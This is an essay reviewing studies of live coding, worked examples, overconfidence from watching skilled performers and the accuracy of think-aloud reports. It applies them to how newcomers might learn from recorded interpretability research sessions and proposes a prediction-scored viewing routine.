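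Each of these experiments has weaknesses. Students who choose a morning lecture may differ from those who choose a later one, two successive classes may differ in ability, and a single session may be too short to change habits. But the experiments don't all share the same weakness, so a single flaw is unlikely to be hiding a large benefit.

### From seeing a process to using it

In the 2023 classroom experiment, students taught with live coding apparently saw the process and could name parts of it, but they didn't use it more than students who had seen much less of it. There are several possible reasons.

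Lectures may be too small a part of the course to produce a measurable difference between the groups. Students also had assignments, labs, a textbook and tutors, all of which could teach both groups the same habits. A strike by teaching assistants cancelled the last two weeks of classes, so students had two weeks to revise by other means before the final exam and the 40-minute task. These conditions could easily hide a small effect, but they don't explain why so few students added print statements straight after watching the instructor do it.

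Perhaps the students were too busy keeping up. Manesh, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding and Improving Student Note-Taking in Live Coding Lectures* by giving 57 students two short live-coding lectures. Students could paste snapshots of the instructor's code into their notes in one lecture, but had to type out any code they wanted to keep in the other. With the snapshots, they reported a lower mental workload, kept up more easily and took fuller notes, but they didn't do significantly better on the quizzes. Pace is probably not the whole explanation, though a quiz after a 15-minute lecture may not detect a change in how somebody programs.

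The students may also have lacked practice. Shah and colleagues next let students try the work themselves, as the theory of cognitive apprenticeship would suggest. In a 2025 experiment, they taught 185 students by plain live coding and 348 by a more active version. One to three times in a lecture, students in the active group spent about five minutes writing a missing part of the instructor's program and a few more discussing it with a neighbour, then watched the instructor's solution.

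The students did become more engaged. Observers in the lecture hall judged 61.5% of the students they watched to be engaged during live coding before an activity and 77.7% after it. But the active group learned no more than the plain group. Among students who got a question wrong before a lecture, 50.7% of the active group and 53.7% of the plain group got it right at the end. The active group's final exam average was also significantly lower, at 85.1 against 89.0, but the gap shrank to about half a point after the researchers adjusted for students' year, subject and previous experience. More mathematics students were in the plain section because a compulsory mathematics class clashed with the active one.

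The active group did better on one process measure. Among students with full marks on the final coding task, those in the active group built their programs in smaller steps, with an average score of 1.40 against 2.08. Practice should produce this kind of change, but this is one significant result among more than 25 comparisons, and the same comparison at midterm slightly favoured the other group.

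This experiment is weaker evidence against practice than it seems. The activities took only about 10 of the 80 minutes, the instructor had never taught this way before, and students got no individual feedback. Students also practised filling in a gap after the instructor had decided how to divide up the problem, whereas someone who pauses a research walkthrough to choose the next experiment practises making the decision. The instructor sometimes asked both groups to predict missing code or a program's output, so the experiment can't show whether making predictions helps. It also had no finished-code group, so it can't show whether either kind of live coding was better than slides.

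### Recorded experts

Most of this evidence concerns lectures. In *Teaching Programming by Revealing Thinking Process* (2022), Lin, Yeh and Tan used videos of experts thinking aloud while they coded, which is closer to a research walkthrough. For a semester, 33 high school students new to programming watched these videos and could add written reflections. Students' coding skills correlated with how much of the experts' coding they watched (0.41) and, a little more strongly, with reflecting on the experts' syntax (0.51).

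Lin and colleagues conclude that watching the experts code improves coding skill. The correlations don't establish this, because keen or able students may both watch more videos and code better. With so few students, the observed correlation of 0.41 is also compatible with a true correlation between about 0.1 and 0.7. The result gives walkthrough makers some encouragement, but to compare the videos with finished code, an experiment would have to give similar students completed programs to study for the same amount of time.

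An earlier study by Tan, Lin and Liou has a similar problem. Over 18 weeks of live-coding videos, students became better at writing programs but didn't understand the concepts any better. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the students would have improved without the videos.

### From programming students to new researchers

About half of the students in the 2023 classroom experiment had never programmed before, so they had to learn what a loop was while the instructor was showing them how to debug one. People who watch an interpretability researcher can often program already and may have trained a small model, so they should have more attention left for the researcher's decisions. This favours walkthroughs, but only for viewers with that background. Soosai Raj and colleagues' data structures students had presumably learned the basics, and they didn't learn more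 from live coding either. Manesh, Pettit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Live Coding in the CS Classroom* that the recent experiments without learning gains all took place in introductory courses, so there is little evidence about more advanced students.

Programming students also have other ways to learn the same habits. If they write too much code at once, they see an error within seconds. Researchers wait much longer to learn whether they chose a good experiment, so they have fewer other ways to learn, and a recording could make a larger difference for them. But slow feedback also makes it harder for viewers to practise what they have seen. If students who practise every week don't adopt a habit from their instructor, a viewer who runs a few experiments a month may not either.

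Of the 22 instructors whom Manesh and colleagues interviewed, 13 regularly made deliberate mistakes. A planted mistake shows students how to fix a known problem, but not how an expert behaves when the cause is unknown. An exploratory session can show a real search for the cause, which is probably more useful to someone who has to do research. But it is harder to follow and covers fewer complete examples per hour than a well-prepared lecture.

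Many of the live-coding students in 2023 found the pace too quick even though they could also watch recordings of their lectures, so being able to pause a recording helps less than one might expect.

Researchers could make the process easier to follow by labelling it. One instructor Manesh and colleagues interviewed teaches a method in which programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it. While live coding, he keeps the method's steps and a list of remaining tasks on a whiteboard. Manesh and colleagues suggest studying whether such aids help students connect a demonstration with the general process. In an exploratory session, the researcher could keep their current guess in a corner of the screen, along with the result that would make them drop it. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be very easy to try.

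The students chose a lecture time without knowing how the instructor would teach, whereas people who watch research walkthroughs seek them out. Keen viewers may pay closer attention and learn more. They would probably also improve faster than others even without the videos, so their success stories are hard to interpret. The classroom results are therefore a better guide to what would happen if a training programme told all its new researchers to watch Nanda's recordings.

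The biggest difference is in what the experimenters measured. Their tasks had known answers and took at most 40 minutes, so students never had to decide whether a question was worth asking or when to give up on an approach. Even within a task, the logs record what students did but not why. Two students might both run their code after every five lines and get the same score, although one predicts the output each time and the other just hopes it works. If live coding had taught the first student to make predictions, Shah and colleagues' measures would probably not have shown it. An experimenter could find out by asking students, before some runs, what they expect to see and what they will do if they are wrong.

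## Laboratory experiments on watching skilled performers

Most of the classroom experiments measured what students learned from watching, but not how much they thought they had improved. Laboratory experiments have measured both. People who repeatedly watch someone perform a skill can become more confident that they could do it, even though they perform no better when they try. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, call this the illusion of skill acquisition.

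Other experiments show that beginners often learn more from studying how somebody else solved a problem than from struggling with it themselves. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the experiments used different tasks and comparisons.

### Twenty viewings and one attempt

Kardas and O'Brien ran six experiments with 2,225 people, 100 of whom only rated other people's performances. In the first, 1,003 people online considered the tablecloth trick, which involves pulling the cloth off a set table without upsetting the dishes. Some watched a five-second video of the trick once, and others watched it 20 times in a row. They then rated their chances of succeeding in a single attempt with no practice, from 1 (no chance) to 7 (certain). The average rating was 3.12 after one viewing and 3.91 after 20.

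Extra time alone didn't have this effect. People who had a minute to read instructions rated themselves 3.14, compared with 3.01 for those who had five seconds. People who just waited at a loading screen rated themselves 2.51 after a minute and 2.53 after five seconds.

Nobody in that experiment pulled a tablecloth, so the next three experiments compared predictions with performance. In the darts experiment, one group predicted their score for a single throw and another group threw. In the other two, the same people made a prediction and then tried the task. In one, people predicted how 100 raters would score their moonwalk out of ten. The other was an online game in which players copied the shape of a maze using a track pad that reversed their movements, and their score was the percentage they matched.

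| Task | Predicted, 1 viewing | Predicted, 20 viewings | Actual, 1 viewing | Actual, 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts (out of 100) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (out of 10) | 3.17 | 4.51 | 3.57 | 3.34 |
| Tracing game (out of 100) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

In all three tasks, people who had watched 20 times expected to do significantly better than people who had watched once, but they didn't. The experiments could have missed a small benefit, since the 95% confidence intervals allow for a true gain of up to 5 points in darts and 7 in the game. But even those gains would be smaller than the 9 and 11 points people expected.

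All three experiments compared 20 viewings with one, and the extra 19 mostly added confidence. Nobody attempted the task without seeing the video, so people may have learned something from the first viewing.

In the last two experiments, Kardas and O'Brien looked for the cause. When they cropped the tablecloth video so that viewers saw the dishes but not the performer's hands, watching it 20 times no longer made people feel significantly more skilled than watching it once. Viewers apparently have to see the steps to believe they are learning them.

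In the final experiment, visitors to a Chicago museum watched someone juggle bowling pins 20 times and rated how much they had learned on a scale from 1 to 7. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling them, and their average rating dropped from 3.06 to 2.23. Ratings hardly changed among visitors who instead spent the minute writing a step-by-step explanation of what the juggler did or reading about the pins' size and weight.

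So a viewer who can explain what a researcher did may still overestimate how well they could do it themselves. For someone learning interpretability, the closest equivalent to holding the pins is probably opening an empty notebook and trying to make the first plot.

### From darts to Danish

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments, but later experiments found similar overconfidence about less physical skills. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022) asked 780 people to imagine landing a small plane after the pilot had become incapacitated. Some first watched a silent video of a landing, less than four minutes long, that didn't show what the pilots' hands were doing. A retired airline pilot called the video "100% useless". In the first experiment, people who had watched it rated their confidence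 that they could land without dying at 37.8 out of 100, compared with 29.4 for people who hadn't.

This result seems to conflict with the one from the cropped tablecloth video, because people became more confident without seeing the pilots' actions. But Jordan and colleagues compared one viewing with none, and a first viewing may raise confidence just by making the scene easier to imagine.

Their second experiment suggests that thinking about the expert's standard first may limit the effect. The video raised confidence by about 10 points when people first answered whether they could land without dying, but by less than 1 point when they first answered whether they could land as well as a pilot. Jordan and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference, so it needs confirming.

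Experiments on language are closer to research, because understanding speech is an entirely mental skill. Jordan, Nielsen and colleagues (2023), in *Den mørke side af semantisk kontekst* ("The dark side of semantic context"), showed people clips of Danish speech with or without English subtitles. In the first of five experiments, the subtitles raised people's predictions of how much they would understand of an unsubtitled clip from the same episode by about 5 percentage points. The subtitles made no difference when the experimenters didn't say where the next clip came from. In later experiments, people who had seen subtitles also expected to understand more Danish in new situations, but they were no better at translating it.

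A researcher's commentary makes unfamiliar code and plots easy to follow, and a viewer may mistake this ease for an ability to make the decisions alone. They may understand Nanda's whole explanation of why he is plotting attention weights, but not know what to plot when they open a different model without his commentary.

Walkthroughs may produce a weaker illusion than the clips in Kardas and O'Brien's experiments, which lasted between three and eight seconds, showed only success and gave no explanation. An exploratory session lasts much longer and includes confusion and failed attempts. Kardas and O'Brien suggest that watching someone work through a learning curve might make people more realistic about their own abilities, but they didn't test this.

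If walkthroughs do cause overconfidence, however, it could last longer than it did in the moonwalk experiment. Of the participants who had watched the moonwalk video 20 times, 58% thought right after their attempt that they had done worse than they predicted. A researcher who is overconfident about choosing projects might not find out for months.

### Watching after a first attempt

Watching may help more once people have tried the task. *Watching to win* (Johanson, Wessels and Friehs, 2026) reports two small experiments in which everyone first played a video game for five minutes, steering around a stream of obstacles. In the first experiment, one person in each pair then kept playing while the other watched. When the watchers played their second session, they survived 10.0 seconds longer on average than in their first. The players improved by only 2.5 seconds between their first and second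 sessions.

That comparison makes watching look more effective than it was. The watchers had more room to improve because they started out much worse, with an average survival time of 12.1 seconds against 19.4. By the end, the players had gained 17.0 seconds from their extra practice.

The second experiment had 69 participants and no such difference at the start. Between their first and second sessions, two groups watched a silent ten-minute recording and a third took a short break.

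| Between the first and second sessions | Gain in average survival time |
|---|---|
| Watched the same obstacles they would face | 4.9 seconds |
| Watched obstacles in random order | 3.7 seconds |
| Took a short break | 3.0 seconds |

Johanson and colleagues conclude that watching helped only when the obstacles came in the same order. Their evidence is thin, because the first group's advantage over the third was right on the threshold of statistical significance and the difference between the two watching groups was not significant. If they are right, viewers learned the course more than the skill. Someone who watches a research walkthrough will never face the same sequence of problems, so they are more like the people who watched random obstacles.

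### Why beginners learn from worked examples

The best evidence for learning from other people's solutions comes from experiments on worked examples, which are written problems with step-by-step solutions. In a modelling example, the learner instead watches someone do the task, in person or on video. Van Gog and Rummel (2010) review research on both kinds of example in *Example-Based Learning* and report that beginners who mostly study worked examples consistently learn more than beginners who mostly solve problems, often in less time.

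The usual explanation is that searching for a solution takes up attention that beginners need for learning. If they don't know the method, they compare where they are with where they want to be and look for any move that narrows the gap. They may get the answer this way, but they learn little about how to solve problems of that type. Studying an example lets them concentrate on why each step follows from the last.

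Studying worked examples has a fairly large benefit in mathematics. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied examples would score higher than about 68% of the students who didn't.

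There seems to be no comparable figure for video modelling of mental tasks. But van Gog and Rummel cite successful experiments on skills less structured than algebra. Worked examples helped people reason about legal cases and recognise designers' styles, and modelling examples helped with writing, collaboration and self-assessment. These skills all require some judgment, though none of the learners had to choose a research question.

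Critics object that the comparison group in many of these experiments solved problems with no help, which is an easy method to beat. Van Gog and Rummel answer that examples have also improved learning, saved time or both when researchers added them to software that already tutored students through the problems.

The comparison also explains why these results don't contradict the disappointing ones for live coding. Students who saw finished code with an explanation were already studying worked examples, so the benefit of examples over unaided practice gives no reason to expect live coding to teach them more. For the same reason, the figure of 0.48 can't be used to choose between watching Nanda's recording and reading his annotated notebook. It does suggest that a beginner may learn more from either than from spending the same hours stuck.

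Worked examples are also much tidier than exploratory sessions, because they include only the steps a student should learn. A researcher at work takes detours and skips steps that have become automatic, and a plot may be off the screen before the viewer understands why it mattered. According to van Gog and Rummel, remembering each step while following the next is especially hard for beginners, and they suggest dividing such recordings into segments.

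An exploratory session also gives viewers several things to learn at once, such as how transformers work, how Nanda runs an experiment and how he decides which experiment to run. The review covers work by Alexander Renkl and colleagues, who recommend that learners concentrate on one kind of content at a time. This is another reason to watch a recording twice, first for the technical content and then for the decisions.

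### Models who make mistakes

Psychologists distinguish mastery models, who perform perfectly, from coping models, who make mistakes, correct them and gradually become less uncertain. Dale Schunk and colleagues compared the two in experiments with schoolchildren, summarised by van Gog and Rummel. In 1985, Schunk and Hanson found that children who struggled with mathematics learned equally well from coping and mastery models of their own age. They learned less from an adult model, and least with no model. In a 1987 experiment, coping models were more effective, and the children who watched them judged themselves closer to the models in ability.

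A coping model is usually a peer who makes mistakes but ends up getting the task right. Exploratory sessions include plenty of mistakes, but Nanda doesn't quite fit this description, because he is far ahead of most of his viewers and apparently missed the bug behind the loss spikes in his first session. Bandura warned that beginners may not recognise a model's errors and may rehearse them, as a viewer would have done by copying Nanda's learning-rate code.

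Whether seeing mistakes helps learners depends on how much they already know. Große and Renkl gave students worked examples in probability. Students who knew more were better at applying the method to quite different problems if they had seen both correct and incorrect solutions, while those who knew less did better with only correct ones. Barbieri and colleagues found that, in mathematics generally, correct examples alone helped more than sets that included incorrect ones.

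The benefit of watching mistakes may also appear late. In an experiment on assertive communication, trainees who saw only good demonstrations were better at reproducing the behaviour immediately, but those who also saw bad ones were better at applying it four weeks later. A quiz straight after a recording could therefore underestimate how much viewers learn from the parts where things go wrong.

*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combines 42 papers on learning from other people's errors. According to its abstract, students learned more from incorrect examples when they were given an explanation of the error, or prompted to explain it themselves, than when they got neither. Researchers who find a bug after recording could help viewers by adding a note explaining it at the point where it first appears.

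### Stated reasons and the choice of expert

Explanations can help with correct examples too. Decker found that videos teaching social skills such as managing conflict worked better with short statements of the principle behind the behaviour. In mathematics and statistics, students learned more when examples grouped their steps and labelled each group with its purpose. In an exploratory session, a label might read "checking whether the result is a bug". The researcher could add these labels afterwards without changing the recording.

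Van Gog and Rummel report that as learners improve, these explanations can quickly become redundant and then start to hinder learning, so viewers should be able to switch them off.

Experts aren't always the best people to give demonstrations. They have done parts of the task so often that they no longer think about each step, which makes them go too fast and struggle to explain what they are doing. In one experiment, beginners performed a task better after instructions from people with somewhat advanced skills than after instructions from experts. But the experts' more abstract instructions seemed to help more with new tasks, and research consists mostly of new tasks. Physiotherapy students also better learned how to take a patient's history from experts' worked examples than from those of advanced students.

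Games research offers some evidence that less experienced people can teach effectively. Johanson and colleagues describe a study by Payne and colleagues in which players learned a technique in the game *League of Legends* equally well from novice and experienced instructors. Payne and colleagues suggested that viewers learn from a novice's mistakes and concrete explanations, and from an expert's more general explanations.

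This makes a case for recordings by researchers with a year or two of experience. They still remember what confused them, and there are many more of them than there are senior researchers like Nanda. Their recordings would probably be more useful for learning to run a first project than for learning to choose an important one.

### When examples stop helping

Worked examples help beginners most, and can be useless or harmful to people who already know how to solve the problem. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. It probably happens because advanced learners have to reconcile the example with a method they already know instead of practising that method. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a recent meta-analysis for which Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues found 60 relevant studies.

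It isn't obvious whether a viewer of walkthroughs counts as a novice or as experienced, because that depends on their knowledge of the particular task. A software engineer may find Nanda's coding too slow and still not know how to choose between two experiments, so they should skip the coding and watch how he makes decisions. Someone who has finished several interpretability projects would probably learn more from starting another than from watching.

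### Trying, predicting and explaining

Quartz's *Watching experts gives people confidence in themselves* reports that Kardas and O'Brien advise against watching now and practising later, and that learners found training videos more effective after trying the skill. Experiments on worked examples support nearly the opposite advice for beginners. In one experiment by van Gog and colleagues, people who studied an example before each problem learned more than people who tried a problem before each example. The second group did no better than people who only solved problems.

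One reason may be that beginners can't tell what went wrong in their own attempt, so they don't know what to look for in the example. Reisslein and colleagues found that beginners gained more when the example came before the problem, while more knowledgeable students gained more from the reverse order. A short first attempt may still help curb a beginner's overconfidence, but they shouldn't expect to learn much from it.

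Practice between examples may also matter less than it seems. In van Gog and colleagues' experiment, people who only studied examples did about as well as people who alternated examples with problems. But the task was structured and had a known method, which research rarely has.

Pausing to predict, as the group of five did with Nanda's first session, has less direct support, and nobody seems to have tested it with recordings of research. In the closest experiments, students filled in the missing steps of partly worked examples, which van Gog and Rummel list as one way to make students process an example more actively. In other experiments, learners studied a procedure and then rehearsed it in their heads. This helped people who already knew something about the task but harmed those who didn't, and the same is probably true of prediction.

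The evidence on explaining the steps to oneself is mixed. Van Gog and Rummel report that it can improve understanding if learners can produce good explanations, which many can't. Thirteen years later, Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when they came with prompts to self-explain, but the meta-analysis of incorrect examples found that such prompts helped. Both results can be right, because a student gains little from explaining a step that is already clear, but has to work out what is wrong with a mistake before learning from it. Viewers should therefore save their explanations for results they predicted wrongly and decisions they wouldn't have made.

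Watching with a partner may help viewers learn more from a recording. Chi and colleagues found that students who watched a recorded tutoring session in pairs, while solving the same problems as the student on screen, learned more than students who watched alone.

### A two-hour viewing routine

These findings suggest a two-hour routine for an exploratory session, though nobody has tested the routine as a whole. It suits someone who can already train a small model. A complete beginner should swap the first two steps.

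| Minutes | What the viewer does |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | Reads the researcher's question, tries to make a start on it, and writes down the first plot they would make and why |
| 15–30 | Watches without pausing, to learn the goal and the tools |
| 30–75 | Watches with about eight two-minute pauses, and writes a prediction in each |
| 75–85 | Scores the predictions and explains the worst two in writing |
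| 85–115 | Works on a variation of the problem without the video |
| 115–120 | Compares the outcome with a forecast made at minute 85 |

A viewer who pauses for 16 minutes of a one-hour sitting gets through 44 minutes of video. At that rate, Nanda's seven hours of published sessions would take about ten sittings.

Viewers don't know when a result is about to appear, so they may pause too late. A language model given the transcript could list a timestamp just before each result without revealing the result.

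In each pause, the viewer writes what they would do next, then a statement about the coming result that will turn out true or false, with a probability. To score it, they count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, subtract this from the probability and square the difference. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. An imaginary viewer of Nanda's first session might have written these four predictions:

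| Prediction | Probability | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two-layer model will learn the task | 0.7 | True | 0.09 |
| The loss will fall smoothly | 0.8 | False | 0.64 |
| The first layer's MLP will produce clean position information | 0.4 | True | 0.36 |
| The second layer will attend only to the previous token | 0.9 | False | 0.81 |

The average is 0.475, which is worse than the 0.25 this viewer would have scored by answering 0.5 every time, which requires no knowledge. The viewer assumed tidy results in their two worst predictions, so those are the ones to explain in writing. Four predictions are far too few to judge anyone by, but ten sittings would produce about 80. Anyone who has already read about this session knows the answers and would need a different recording.

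Viewers shouldn't score their decisions by whether the researcher made the same ones. Someone who paused at the loss spikes and wrote "plot the learning rate" would have disagreed with Nanda and found the bug. It is better for viewers to ask what each choice would have revealed, and to try their own if the code is available.

For the variation, the viewer could train the model to output the token two places back instead of one, then try to find out how it does this. An AI agent can write the code, but the viewer should choose the plots and decide what they mean. Before starting, they should ask whether they could do this as well as the researcher, since the experiment on landing a plane suggests that asking this keeps people realistic. They then write down the probability that within 30 minutes they will have an answer they can defend.

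A viewer whose forecasts average 80% over ten sittings but who succeeds only four times is overconfident. They may have been just as overconfident before watching, so it helps to make a similar forecast at minute 0 and see whether it rises during the video.

The viewer may improve over the ten sittings because of the practice rather than the videos. To get some idea of whether the videos help, the viewer could toss a coin before each sitting and, on tails, study the researcher's notebook instead of the recording. With about five sittings of each kind, one person could detect only a large difference, but a group of 20 who pooled their results would have about 100 of each.

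## Studies of whether thinking aloud reports the real thinking

Viewers who write down predictions can check them against what the researcher does next, but they have to take the researcher's reasons on trust. If a researcher says she reran a test to rule out a bug, but she always reruns it out of habit, viewers learn the wrong reason. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how well people can report their own thinking. The accuracy of these reports depends heavily on whether people voice a thought as they have it or explain it to somebody.

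### Voicing a thought and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out what became the dominant theory of thinking aloud. According to the theory, people can reliably report what they are attending to at that moment. Saying a thought that is already in words hardly disturbs it. Speakers have to put a mental picture into words first, which takes longer but shouldn't change the next thought. But when speakers have to report something they wouldn't otherwise have attended to, such as a motive or where they are looking, they have to work it out, and the extra work can change how they do the task.

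*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) illustrates plain thinking aloud with someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head, who might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". Anyone who knows the problem can tell that they multiplied 24 by 6 and then by 30, but the remarks wouldn't teach a child to multiply. But people who explain their thinking to a listener correct their slips and make clear what they are referring to. They also tend to switch to more orderly methods, because those are easier to describe.

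Research walkthroughs mix thinking aloud with explaining. Suppose a researcher expects one attention head to stand out in a plot, and none does. She might mutter, "Flat. All flat? Loss was fine. Oh, the mean, it's the mean." A minute later she might tell her viewers, "I'm plotting each head separately now, because an average can hide one head that stands out." The muttering is probably closer to her thoughts, but a beginner would struggle to learn from it. The explanation contains a useful rule, but she may have composed it after deciding what to do. If she followed the standard laboratory advice to concentrate on the task and explain nothing, her recording would reflect her thinking more faithfully but teach viewers less.

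### How talking changes the work

In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies of whether talking affects how well people do a task. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that Fox and colleagues found no effect when people merely voiced their thoughts, but that people who also had to explain their thoughts performed better than they would have in silence.

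Ericsson was testing his own theory, but later experiments by other people mostly support it for plain thinking aloud. In the largest so far, *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 640 people thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They found the answer 49% of the time, compared with 53% for a silent group of 60 people working on the same problems, a gap that could just about be chance (p = 0.067). Talking made people about 6% slower. Both groups found the same problems hard, so there is no sign that talking changed their approach. *Tell Us What You Really Think* also reports that thinking aloud caused no disruption on a test of whether people reflect before they answer.

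An average near zero can result from gains on some tasks and losses on others. For *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four kinds of problem and compared thinking aloud with working silently.

| Task | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two gambles | 20 points higher | 22% longer |
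| Adding three three-digit numbers | 14 points lower | 7% longer (not significant) |
| Solving anagrams | No significant change | 44% longer |
| Completing visual patterns | No significant change | 7% longer (not significant) |

Only six students did each task in each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the results fit poorly with Ericsson and Simon's theory, which predicts that thinking aloud won't change accuracy on the gambles but may cause trouble with the patterns, because people have to translate them from pictures into words.

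Russo and colleagues suspect that students stopped taking shortcuts on the gambles because they expected somebody to examine their mistakes. A researcher with an audience may likewise run a check she would normally skip. Copying the check does viewers no harm, but they may overestimate how careful experts are.

Testing whether talking disturbs the work is much easier than testing whether the words are true or complete. Someone could work exactly as usual and leave half of their thoughts unsaid. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the game, even though software prompted people to speak when they went quiet. Paid volunteers may try less hard to keep talking than a researcher who wants to teach. In the remaining recordings, people mentioned an intermediate goal, such as making a 6 and a 4, only 9% of the time. They may rarely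 have had such a goal, or they may have planned without saying so.

### Plausible reasons and actual causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people who explain a decision usually don't observe what caused it. Instead, they pick a cause that sounds plausible, much as an outsider would. *Stranger than Fiction* describes one of their experiments, in which people in a consumer survey chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right but didn't mention its position when they gave their reasons. A researcher could likewise open the last of twelve similar plots in a row because of its position, then tell viewers that its shape had caught her eye.

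Nisbett and Wilson also cite an older experiment that is closer to research because people had to come up with an idea. In 1931, Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically thought of this solution within 45 seconds. He then asked how they had got the idea. One participant, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the real one had not.

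Ericsson and Simon reply that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence comes from reports people gave afterwards. People forget their thoughts, and if an interviewer asks about something they never attended to, they can only guess. This is a fair defence of thinking aloud, but it helps viewers less than it seems to. Maier asked his question immediately, so forgetting was probably not the main problem. If his participants had been thinking aloud, they might have said "swing it, I need a weight" without mentioning the hint. Their reports would have been accurate, but a listener still wouldn't have known where the idea came from. Likewise, viewers of a walkthrough may hear a researcher's hypothesis as soon as she thinks of it but not learn what in the last three plots suggested it.

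More recent evidence suggests that people have more insight into some of their decisions than Nisbett and Wilson thought. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found that people who had chosen between options such as rental homes described their decision process more accurately than observers did. The observers were also quite accurate, so some of the choosers' accuracy may have come from sensible guessing.

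Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people tend to name the right cause when it is easy to notice and a plausible reason for what they did. A viewer can therefore put some trust in a researcher who says she is zooming in because of a huge spike. Her account of why she dropped one promising idea for another is riskier to trust, since tiredness or the order in which she thought of them might have played a part. A stated reason can be worth learning even if it didn't cause the decision. For example, a researcher might say she plotted attention heads separately because an average can hide a single important one. If something else prompted her, the viewer still learns a sound rule, but not what would prompt an expert to use it.

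### What experts leave out

Experts also unintentionally leave out a lot when they teach. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, then compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps. On average, the surgeons left out 51% of the 27 actions, 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge and 73% of the five decisions. They said how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

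The same surgeons then took part in a cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that takes an expert through a task decision by decision. They described 44% of the steps before any prompting and only 66% with prompts, a gain of about 11 steps.

These percentages are rough because they come from three surgeons and five decisions. Other surgeons helped produce the list, so some omissions may be steps that a particular surgeon doesn't use. A screen recording would show many of the actions even if the researcher didn't mention them, but it wouldn't show the decisions, which the surgeons omitted most often.

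In *Experimental design and analysis strategies* (2007), David Feldon found that researchers could clearly describe their overall strategy, such as starting from a strong prediction or keeping every design as simple as possible, but left out at least 48% of the steps they took in designing studies and evaluating results. For *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (2010), he had researchers with different amounts of experience design simulated experiments and analyse the data. Their explanations of how they solved the problems were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more common when the thinking was more abstract, such as building a mental model or assessing a situation. This is a problem for walkthroughs, because research judgment consists largely of that sort of thinking. But Feldon studied explanations, and what researchers say to themselves as they work may be more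 accurate.

Experts don't do everything automatically, though. Ericsson and Simon point to chess masters who thought aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position. Such experts voice planning, evaluation and reasoning that help them outperform others. The chess masters were solving a new problem, whereas the surgeons were describing a procedure they knew well.

An exploratory session contains both kinds of work. A researcher setting up her fiftieth training run is more like the surgeons, and will probably make several choices without noticing. When the run goes wrong, she is more like the chess players and has to think about what to do. But the hardest moments are also difficult to narrate, as Matuschak found when he got stuck on stream. Van Gog, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues also note in *Uncovering cognitive processes* (2008) that people struggle to report their thoughts during mentally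 demanding tasks. The fullest narration should therefore come from moderately difficult decisions, which need some thought but leave the researcher enough attention to talk.

### Which parts of judgment viewers hear

These studies suggest how much of each part of their research judgment researchers are likely to voice, but nobody has measured this in alignment recordings. Interviewers who use cognitive task analysis ask about alternatives and when to choose each one, and similar questions might bring out some of what researchers leave unsaid.

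| Part of judgment | What the narration probably contains | A question that might bring out more |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | The step itself, often with a reason | What else could you do here? |
| Predicting a result | A guess, if the researcher has to think about it | What result would surprise you? |
| Finding a plot odd | "That's weird", but not always what is weird | What would a normal plot look like? |
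| Routine checks | Very little, though some are visible on screen | What did you just check? |
| Rejecting an idea | The ideas she considered, but not those she never took seriously | Why isn't that worth trying? |
| Deciding to stop | The decision and a plausible reason | What would have made you carry on? |

Specific answers are more credible than general ones. Ericsson and Simon make this point about people who say they solved a problem by setting intermediate goals. Anyone could say "yes" when asked whether they did this, so that answer proves little. An answer is harder to dismiss as a guess if the person immediately names a particular goal that fits the problem and the other evidence of what they did. Similarly, a researcher tells viewers more by saying she suspected the third line of her data loader than by saying she always looks for bugs first.

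### Questions during the session

A live audience can ask these questions while the researcher still remembers what she was thinking. But viewers can't ask about a step they don't notice, and beginners will miss many. Questions about reasons also turn thinking aloud into explaining, which may make her work more orderly.

The best time to ask a researcher why she chose an experiment is probably after she has chosen it and before she sees the result. The question can't change a decision she has already made, and she doesn't yet know whether it will look clever. If the code takes a minute to run, she can answer while she waits. This is only an inference from laboratory studies, because there seems to be no research on whether an audience's questions recover the reasons an expert leaves out.

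### Commentary on one's own recording

A researcher can also watch the recording afterwards and say what she was thinking. Plain recall is a poor way to recover those thoughts. Russo and colleagues asked students what they had been thinking immediately after each problem. Students who could see only their answers made between 25% and 74% fewer statements than students who thought aloud. On addition problems, students who could see the original problem made more statements than those who thought aloud (13.3 per problem against 10.1), but Russo and colleagues suspect that the students reconstructed some of these by working out how one would do the sum.

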